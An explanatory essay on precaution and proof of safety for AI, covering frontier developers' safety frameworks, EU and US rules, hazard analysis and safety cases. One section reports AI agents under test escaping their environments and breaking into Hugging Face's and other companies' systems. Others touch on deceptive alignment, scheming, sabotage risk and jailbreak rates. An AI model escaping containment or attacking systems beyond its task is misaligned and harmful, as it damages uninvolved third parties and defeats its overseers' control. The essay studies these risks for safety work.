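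The most useful reply is that precautions should be proportionate. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), rules out any precaution that the same version of the principle would forbid. If a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is enough to ban a drug, it is also enough to rule out the ban if the ban carries a similar chance. Among the precautions that pass, Steel prefers the cheaper ones. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidance on the principle, precautions should likewise be proportionate, take account of the consequences of inaction, and remain open to revision as the evidence improves. The guidance treats reversing the burden of proof as suitable for some products, such as drugs and pesticides, but not as a general rule.

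This approach answers Sunstein's objection by adding options between full release and none. For example, the city could let its software flag claims for caseworkers while the supplier tests it on another 2,000 claims. The approach also suggests that the burden of proof should grow with the possible harm, as the standard of care does in international law. The strong principle is unworkable if applied to every possible harm, but it is defensible for the few harms that nobody could repair.

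### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, face this problem several times a year. They organize their precautions around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless its developer adds safeguards. At one of Anthropic's thresholds, for instance, a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons.

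Tests for dangerous abilities can often show that a model lacks an ability, but not that it has one. Someone who can't open a cheap padlock can't crack a bank safe, but opening the padlock doesn't prove they can crack the safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a pass doesn't establish that it has. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, which then no longer rule anything out. Showing that a model could help a novice make a weapon would take an experiment that nobody should run. A growing number of models therefore can't be shown either to have these abilities or to lack them.

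In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether and how to release Claude Opus 4. In one of its trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. A good plan is still a long way from a working weapon. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it announced that it would release the model with stronger filters against help with such weapons and better security against theft of the weights. It called the step precautionary and provisional.

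Anthropic thus placed the burden of proof on the claim that Opus 4 was safe without more protection, but it did not require certainty before releasing the model. The choice was fairly easy because the precaution's drawbacks were small compared with the danger. A filter that blocks a biologist's legitimate question wastes some of the biologist's time, but it also makes a biological attack less likely.

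It has since become harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that the judgment was "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' or developers' work, even though the company's policy required such a report only if the model had crossed the threshold.

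OpenAI faced a similar decision with higher stakes when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. As it announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it stopped any internal work on the unfinished model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for proof of danger, it would have developed Astra under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks.

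OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). By then it believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve got past the model's own training, so OpenAI relies on further layers, including filters and account monitoring, to stop these. Outsiders would find it very hard to prove that these layers are enough, and no outsider had to agree before the release.

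### What the developers promise

The three companies' current frameworks all call for a case that a dangerous model is safe enough, but the companies differ in how firmly they commit to making one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI classified Astra under its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025.

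| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer should show | A "strong argument" against catastrophic harm, recommended for the whole industry | Risks "sufficiently minimized", before release at the High level and already during development at Critical | Residual risk is acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Handling of doubt about a threshold | Reports the remaining risk and the reasons for accepting it | Has treated thresholds it could not rule out as crossed | Sets alert thresholds intended to give warning before a model reaches a critical level |
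| Who decides | The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for everyone, and states that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

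The argument has some force, because the public faces the combined risk from all developers. But any developer can use it to justify continuing, and if they all do, nobody stops. An arms trader makes the same defense when he says the dictator could buy the weapons elsewhere. Anthropic does promise to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. The first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

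Google DeepMind may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it can lower the standard over time. If one company releases a poorly protected model, a second can cite it to justify its own release, and a third can then cite both. Anthropic has a partial check against this. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its board and an independent trust must approve the report on the model's risks.

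Thresholds also determine where the burden of proof lies. If Google DeepMind's assessment indicates that a model is below all of them, the company accepts the risk under its framework without a safety case. The threshold for models that might evade human oversight is an exception. A model reaches it when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control, so doubt alone is enough to require more safeguards.

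AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the general public for the time being.

All these frameworks let the developer judge its own evidence. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, considers it an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A burden of proof constrains a company much less when the company itself decides whether it has met it. Even a sincere developer can accept its own safety argument too soon when it has invested billions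 of dollars in the model.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI laboratories to agree on these limits, with safeguards required before each increase in capability. This would apply the rule "withhold unless safety is shown" to every laboratory at once, which would address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone. It is only a proposal, and somebody would still have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

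### The European code of practice

The EU already requires frontier developers to justify the risks they accept. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they are so capable that they could do harm on a large scale. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show that its own methods are adequate.

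Under the code, a developer identifies the systemic risks of its model and analyzes each one. It must consider at least four: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then decides how much of each risk is acceptable and explains why. It normally sets these limits by defining measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may release the model only if it finds that the risks are acceptable. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report with its reasoning.

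The code therefore leaves the level of acceptable risk to the developer, much as Article 9 of the AI Act does for high-risk systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the code, covers risks of severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the residual risk is too high. When the risk is acceptable, it records the reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. These conditions serve the same purpose as the stopping conditions in UNESCO's questionnaire.

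For manipulation, however, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. That may well be true, since an election campaign is difficult to simulate in a laboratory. But relying on monitoring means that much of the evidence about this risk will come from people already exposed to it.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

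These powers divide the burden of proof. The developer has to produce the evidence, and the Commission can fine it for failing to do so, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release. After evaluating a model, the Commission can order new safeguards only if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A developer with complete documentation and inconclusive test results can therefore release its model and keep selling it until the Commission finds stronger evidence of risk.

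### Approval before release in the American bills

American lawmakers are considering whether to reverse that order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

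The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to obtain approval before they release an advanced model, as is the rule for drugs. If the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator can withhold approval. If developers may instead release models freely unless a regulator blocks them as dangerous, the regulator has to find a reason to act, probably in a hurry and with less information than the company has.

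Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, which could make it harder for the regulator to explain why a particular model is too dangerous. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even when the regulator hasn't noticed a problem, but compensation comes after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

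The best argument for requiring approval is that developers know the most about their own models and have the money to test them. If they can't sell a model until they have shown it is safe, they will look for the evidence instead of avoiding it. Sunstein argues that a regulator will tend to wait too long, because it gets blamed when something it approved causes a disaster, but seldom when people miss out on benefits. The regulator would also need staff who can judge safety arguments as well as the companies that write them can. A reasonable compromise would be to require approval only above a high capability threshold, where the possible loss is large enough to justify the delay.

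### What precautions cost

Removing a dangerous ability from a model is hard. The Chinese company Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the new model was still far better at hacking. Presumably it had learned much of what it needed from ordinary programming.

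Moonshot published the weights in November, which helps explain why it kept the skill out of the model instead of relying on filters and account checks. Those safeguards are useless once people can run a model on their own computers, whereas a skill the model never learned stays missing until somebody teaches it. But Moonshot could not withhold the skill only from criminals. A hospital's security team that uses the model to find weaknesses in its own network also gets the weaker version.

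Anthropic restricted access instead. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This makes the model's capabilities in these fields available to defenders but not to most attackers, so it is probably the better targeted of the two measures. But a small clinic or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large company, and Anthropic can misjudge whom to trust. The restriction also fails if someone steals the weights.

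OpenAI similarly limited Astra, giving a small group of testers first access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities. The company acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on repairing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring may also interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security, particularly long ones. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring during development adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

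A duty to preclude harm has to count the losses caused by making defenders wait for a system, because a hospital that can't repair a flaw in time is also harmed. The delay can still be justified, because a defender who has to wait a month can usually catch up, while nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid.

### When the test does the damage

Requiring more evidence before release can itself cause harm, because tests for dangerous abilities can be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The assessment was meant to prevent such harm, but it harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

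OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks, separating its test environments more strictly from the internet and extending its monitoring. It also built a new test from the original test's hardest tasks, adding decoy targets that a model might attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had good reason not to rely on the model's behavior alone, since an agent had already escaped from one test environment.

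As this case shows, testing can itself be dangerous. To find out whether a model can carry out an attack, testers often have to switch off its safeguards and give it tools, which makes it more dangerous than the version customers will use. A weaker test would be safer but might miss the ability. The tests therefore need their own risk assessment, and before starting, testers should have good reason to think that the test environment will contain the model. Requiring approval before release would not be enough, since the model being tested may not be on sale. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, might notice the problem earlier.

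It is uncertain whether European law covers harm of this kind. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption applies to such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

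The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". It defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data. An agent that breaks into a real company's computers is acting in the real world, but the companies can reply that they intended to stay inside a simulation, and that an accident is not a trial. Read literally, the definition favors them, with the odd result that a developer who deliberately tests in the open has more duties under the Act than one whose containment fails.

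The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale, because the exemption covers only what happens before then. It can also cite the code of practice, under which developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Even if the exemption applies, the victims can rely on ordinary laws against hacking and negligence. UNESCO's duty has no comparable gap, because its definition of an AI system's life cycle begins with research.

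## How do hazard analysis and assurance cases argue that harm is prevented?

A developer who can't prove that a system will never do harm can still give reasons for thinking it safe enough. Safety engineers usually do this in two stages. The first is hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways harm could happen. The second is an assurance case, which argues, with evidence, that their measures deal with the hazards they found. The strength of that argument depends on how thorough the search was, because even a sound assurance case doesn't protect against hazards that the analysis missed.

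### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Researchers increasingly apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method of hazard analysis, to AI. It is based on the idea that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, "none of which may have failed", as the engineer Nancy Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. These include death and injury, but can also include the loss of anything else people value. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, includes loss of fairness. For the city's benefits software, one loss is that an eligible claimant doesn't receive her money. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. In this example, the hazard is a stop order in the payment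 system against an eligible claimant. She won't receive her money unless somebody cancels the order before payday.

The analyst turns the hazard into a constraint by stating that it must not happen. Here, the payment system must never hold a stop order against an eligible claimant. This is as absolute as UNESCO's "preclude", so the analyst adds a second constraint for when the first fails, which is that somebody must find and cancel the order before payday. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) has a similar pair of constraints for advanced models. The safeguards must always match what the model can do, and if they no longer do, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

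The analyst draws a diagram of the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. In the city, the software recommends a stop, a caseworker confirms or rejects it, a manager decides how many files a caseworker should finish in a day, and the supplier updates the software. Feedback includes claimants' documents and appeals. The diagram should show how people really work. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) notes that a tool meant only to advise doctors effectively becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it.

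**Unsafe control actions.** For every instruction in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways in which it could create a hazard. For the caseworker's confirmation of a stop, they might look like this:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The caseworker lets a payment continue after the claimant has moved abroad |
| Taking it creates a hazard | The caseworker confirms a stop for the wrong person |
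| The timing or order is wrong | The caseworker confirms a stop before the claimant's latest payslip has reached the file |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The caseworker leaves a stop in place after the claimant has proved that she qualifies |

**Loss scenarios.** The analyst finally works out why somebody would take the unsafe action. Several things could lead a caseworker to confirm a stop before the payslip arrives:

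- The mail room takes a week to scan documents, and the caseworker's screen doesn't show that one is on its way.
- The caseworker believes that the software flags only complete files.
- The manager expects 60 files a day, which leaves no time to call the claimant.
- The supplier's last update made the software flag claims earlier in the month, and nobody told the mail room.

Each scenario suggests a preventive measure. For example, the city could lock the "confirm" button until the mail room has scanned everything it has received.

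In these scenarios, the software correctly analyzes the file it has, and the caseworker does what the manager expects. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that an AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. The supplier could test its software on 3,000 complete files without discovering the problem, because none of them would be missing a payslip.

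### What analysts have found in AI systems

An older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. The analyst lists how each could fail, with the effects, causes and existing checks, and gives three scores from 1 to 10:

> risk priority number = severity × likelihood of occurrence × difficulty of detection

The result helps engineers decide what to fix first, but it can mislead them by giving a deadly failure and a mild one the same score. A failure that would kill somebody, almost never happens and is impossible to notice scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100. A fairly mild failure that happens more often and is easier to notice can also score 4 × 5 × 5 = 100.

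In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to software that turns text into pictures. For the step of preparing training data, they found 22 possible failures with FMEA, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications, and 22 unsafe control actions with STPA. Both analyses identified the problem of a filter for foreign words that also removes new English words. Such words often come from marginalized groups, so the finished model might serve artists from those groups badly. Only the STPA analysis covered problems between teams, such as a responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

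The results are impressive for analyses that took only 10 to 12 hours each, but the short time also limits them. Rismani and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and none of them had more than ten years' experience in safety engineering. They had no complete list of the real hazards to compare with their own, so nobody knows how many they missed. Newer versions of FMEA may miss fewer of the problems that arise between people. The version in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes organizational causes, such as unclear rules on whom to alert, and people's tendency to trust automation.

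In their later study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analyzed an alert for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and text-to-image tools. They found that an audit of the sepsis model alone could show acceptable accuracy even when a doctor misread its alerts and misdiagnosed a baby. They also had to add a type of scenario seldom needed for older technology, in which retraining or new uses outpace the safeguards. The method represents every relationship as control and feedback, which poorly describes colleagues who influence each other informally, and its results depend on what the analyst chooses to include. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists.

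Two Dutch studies deal with systems much like the city's. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, examined a model that Rotterdam used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. They identified five scenarios of inadequate control:

- poor or biased data
- staff who could not interpret the model's results
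- recipients who never learned that a model had selected them
- complaints that came too late
- repeated investigations of people already cleared

Buszydlik and colleagues concluded that even ideal software for explaining a model's decisions, a popular remedy for opaque AI, could reasonably mitigate only two of the five. For instance, better explanations would not stop the city from investigating the same innocent person again.

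*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe) studies the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. One cause was a box marked "1x1" on a family's file. The mark meant that the case should be reviewed, but staff at the debt collection center took it to mean proven fraud and refused those families a personal payment plan. Another cause was a list of suspects whose data the authority also used to train its risk models, so being on the list brought more scrutiny and made a finding of fraud more likely. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

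These studies explain well how the harm could arise, but they came after auditors and journalists had found the victims, when missing feedback is much easier to diagram. Analysts of a very large system may also identify hazards too vague to act on. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe analyzed Dutch social security as a whole in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*. One of their hazards was that algorithms use "flawed logic", and they found it difficult to derive specific constraints.

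There is some evidence that STPA would help if companies used it early. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, analyzing the reliability of a service. They found defects and could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had known about them from the start. But Mylius found that the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies include workshops and expert discussions, with no systematic method for finding hazards.

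### From a list of hazards to an argument

An assurance case organizes what engineers know about a system so that somebody else can check their reasoning. If it concerns safety alone, it is a safety case. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, according to Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. The writer starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The city's case might contain the following:

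| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The software and caseworkers together wrongly stop the payments of at most one in 1,000 eligible claimants a year |
| Sub-claims | Analysts have found the important ways in which this can happen. The software wrongly flags at most one in 100 eligible claimants. Caseworkers catch nine in ten of these mistakes |
| Evidence | The STPA records, a test on old claims, and a trial in which supervisors planted mistakes among the flagged files |
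| Assumptions | Next year's claims resemble those in the test. Caseworkers have 20 minutes for each file |
| Defeater | Caseworkers were more careful than usual because they knew about the trial |

A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. One is that caseworkers might catch only six in ten mistakes on a normal day. The software and caseworkers together would then wrongly stop the payments of one in 250 claimants, four times the limit. Another is that the planted mistakes may have been too easy. A payslip that the software misreads may well confuse a caseworker too, so the mistakes that reach caseworkers could be the ones they are worst at spotting.

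The city can respond to a defeater by gathering better evidence (such as from a second, unannounced trial), changing the system, or making the top claim more modest. If it can do none of these, it should leave the defeater visible in the case. Even a good case provides only "defeasible reasons for believing that a claim is true" (quoted in Porter and colleagues), which are reasons that new evidence can overturn.

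### Justified and unjustified harm

Porter and her co-authors extended assurance cases from safety to ethics. The top claim in their template is that using a system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. They define this to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The main arguments for this claim correspond to the four principles of medical ethics, and an argument about transparency supports them.

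Under non-maleficence, the writer claims only that the system "does not cause unjustified harm" to the groups that bear its risks. Porter and colleagues accept that exposing people to a risk can be justifiable. The risk may be small and improbable, the people who bear it may also benefit, or the benefits may be overriding. To support the claim, the writer has to show four things about each hazard for each group:

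- what kind of hazard it is, such as physical or psychological
- how likely it is, with empirical evidence
- how severe it is
- that somebody will monitor and control it for as long as the system is in use

The writer then records the residual risks by group in a table, which UNESCO's questionnaire does not have. Separate tables cover the benefits to each group and the limits on people's autonomy.

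In the argument about justice, the writer combines these tables to decide who may bear the remaining risk. Drawing on Hansson's work on the ethics of risk, Porter and colleagues rule out three situations: a group bears risk without any benefit, a group bears risk for a minimal benefit without compensation, or someone who bears risk has their autonomy unduly limited. If the developer can't fix such a problem, the system should not go into use. The writer must also show that the system won't entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, discuss the tables and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise.

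The paper's example is an imaginary robo-taxi service. Taxi drivers who may lose their work would need retraining, other jobs or similar compensation. The council might have to publish air quality data and reconsider the service if pollution exceeded an agreed limit. The city's benefits software would fail the test if taxpayers got all the savings and claimants got only the risk of a stopped payment. It would do better if claimants also got faster decisions.

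This prevents a developer from justifying harm to one group merely by pointing to large benefits for another. But the compensation rule could still let a developer pay people a little and carry on. The definition of "ethically acceptable" has to rule this out. For example, a claimant who might lose her home could reasonably reject a system that offers her a €20 voucher in return.

Porter and colleagues' template also leaves open how much psychological harm, loss of privacy or discrimination is tolerable, and who counts as affected. The affected could include people who mine the minerals for computer chips, or future generations who live with the pollution. The case is much easier to make if the developer leaves these people out.

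### Safety cases for frontier models

Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have become prominent in the policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas. Feakins sees limitations in how AI alignment researchers have approached these cases and draws on established safety engineering to improve them. The paper's case study concerns dangerous weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. It builds on earlier theoretical "sketches" of safety cases, which help researchers work out the method but don't show that any real model is safe.

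*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a company called RobotCorp, whose top claim includes a safety target of 1 in 10,000. The case builds on an earlier one from Google DeepMind that relied on inability, the argument that a model can't do the harm because it lacks necessary skills such as stealth and awareness of its own situation. The RobotCorp case relies mostly on control, meaning oversight and other safeguards. This change is sensible because an inability argument fails once a new model acquires the skills. According to the paper, there is even a strong case for removing the inability argument altogether.

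The safety case is weakest in its top-level claim. A table of defeaters records that there is "no derivation of the numeric target and no confidence assessment", and lists this problem as open and of moderate severity. That rating seems too mild, because nobody can tell why the target should be 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, or whether the case meets it. Tests alone could hardly show that it does, because the rule of three would require 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Still, the table is a good example of how to write a safety case, because regulators can use it to see exactly which parts to challenge.

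Safety cases for the most capable AI models may remain weaker than those for aircraft. Mylius cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance. He thinks it is too hard to secure the models well enough and to deal with the risk that a model is scheming against its developers.

### How much confidence does an argument deserve?

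An argument can be weak even if every step in it looks strong. Suppose a top claim depends on ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is:

> 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To be 95% confident in an argument that depends on ten independent steps, the writer needs about 99.5% confidence in each step. If the writer is 95% confident in each step and the steps are not independent, confidence in the whole argument can be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps can be wrong together, to 95%, if the steps are either all right or all wrong.

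A flawed argument does not make a system dangerous, but it leaves the risk unknown. Suppose a case puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, the argument has a 60% chance of being sound, and the risk is 1 in 100 if it is flawed. The overall risk is then:

> 0.6 × 1/10,000 + 0.4 × 1/100 ≈ 1/250

This is 40 times the figure in the case. Even if the argument has a 99% chance of being sound, the overall risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the stated figure. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the argument may matter more than the number it produces.

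A second, separate argument for the same claim can greatly increase confidence in it. If either of two independent arguments would be enough to support the claim, and each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. But arguments that look separate often share an assumption. Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill and evidence that its safeguards work may both depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in normal use.

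These calculations need probabilities for the individual steps, and those usually come from someone's judgment. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any technique for calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate such figures to create "an illusion of rigor".

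Some engineers prefer to count defeaters, so a case that has answered eight of its ten known defeaters scores eight out of ten. This avoids made-up percentages, but a writer who thinks of only two defeaters and answers both gets a perfect score. Numbers are probably most useful for finding the step that most affects the result. In the city's case, a small change in how many mistakes caseworkers catch changes the result a lot, so the city should spend any further money on studying the caseworkers.

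### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his official review of 2009 (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). The case was full of errors and "missed the key dangers". Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

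Leveson sees this as a problem with safety cases in general. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), and someone whose job is to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for signs of safety. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she added that reviewers have the same bias. She thinks detailed rules drawn from past accidents work better. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Writing the case can also take time away from making the system safe. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so.

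Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the risk of confirmation bias seriously but reject some other objections, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Leveson has also argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, a statement that attracted particular attention according to *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. This comparison is weak evidence because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous with or without a safety case, and Britain introduced the requirement there in response to a disaster. But supporters have no strong evidence either, since Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the effectiveness of safety cases is mostly untested.

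Leveson's alternative is harder to apply to frontier AI than to aircraft, because there have been few accidents to learn from and the models change every few months. It is more promising for benefits systems. After the Dutch scandal, a government could forbid its staff to treat an unverified mark on a file as proof of fraud.

There are three main ways to make a safety case less one-sided. The first is independent review. To counter the reviewers' bias, the city could pay them to write a case that the software is unsafe, and give them the raw test results as well as the supplier's summary.

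Writers can also search for defeaters. STPA is useful for this because the analyst starts with a loss and works out how it could happen, instead of assuming the system is safe and defending it. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reasons, assumptions and severity for each defeater, and explaining any decision to dismiss one. For example, the city might dismiss the worry about busy caseworkers because it has just hired ten more. With that reason on record, somebody can reopen the question if the city later cuts those jobs.

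Finally, the owner of the case has to keep it up to date while the system is in use. Haddon-Cave wrote that safety cases should be "about managing risk, not assuming safety", and a case can't help people manage risk if nobody reads it after the launch. The city should review its case whenever the supplier updates the software, the benefit rules change or caseworkers get more files to check. It should also compare the top claim with what happens to claimants. The claim is that at most 100 of 100,000 eligible claimants have their payments wrongly stopped each year, so if 150 of them win appeals over payments stopped in one year, the claim is false.

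## Can an AI system be made to block its own harmful actions?

People write and review an assurance case, but they can't review every action an AI system takes. Some researchers therefore want to build in a check that would assess each action just before the system takes it and block the harmful ones. In the city's benefits office, such a check would look at every stop order and hold back any that would probably cut off an eligible claimant. Early versions used rules that engineers wrote by hand, while later ones estimate the probability of harm.

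### Rules written in advance

In 2016, Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster published ETHAN, an early program for choosing between plans ethically when an unmanned aircraft is in an emergency. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that a planner proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate, for example by causing a collision or breaking the rules of the air. ETHAN then ranks those principles and favors the plan with the fewest and least serious violations. In a landing example from *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), one option is a field with overhead power lines, where the aircraft might damage critical infrastructure.

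The team verified ETHAN with model checking, in which a computer works through every state a program can reach. They proved that ETHAN violates a principle only if all other options are worse. The proof covers the choice between plans but not the labels. If the planner overlooks a school beside the field, ETHAN can follow its ranking correctly and still land next to it.

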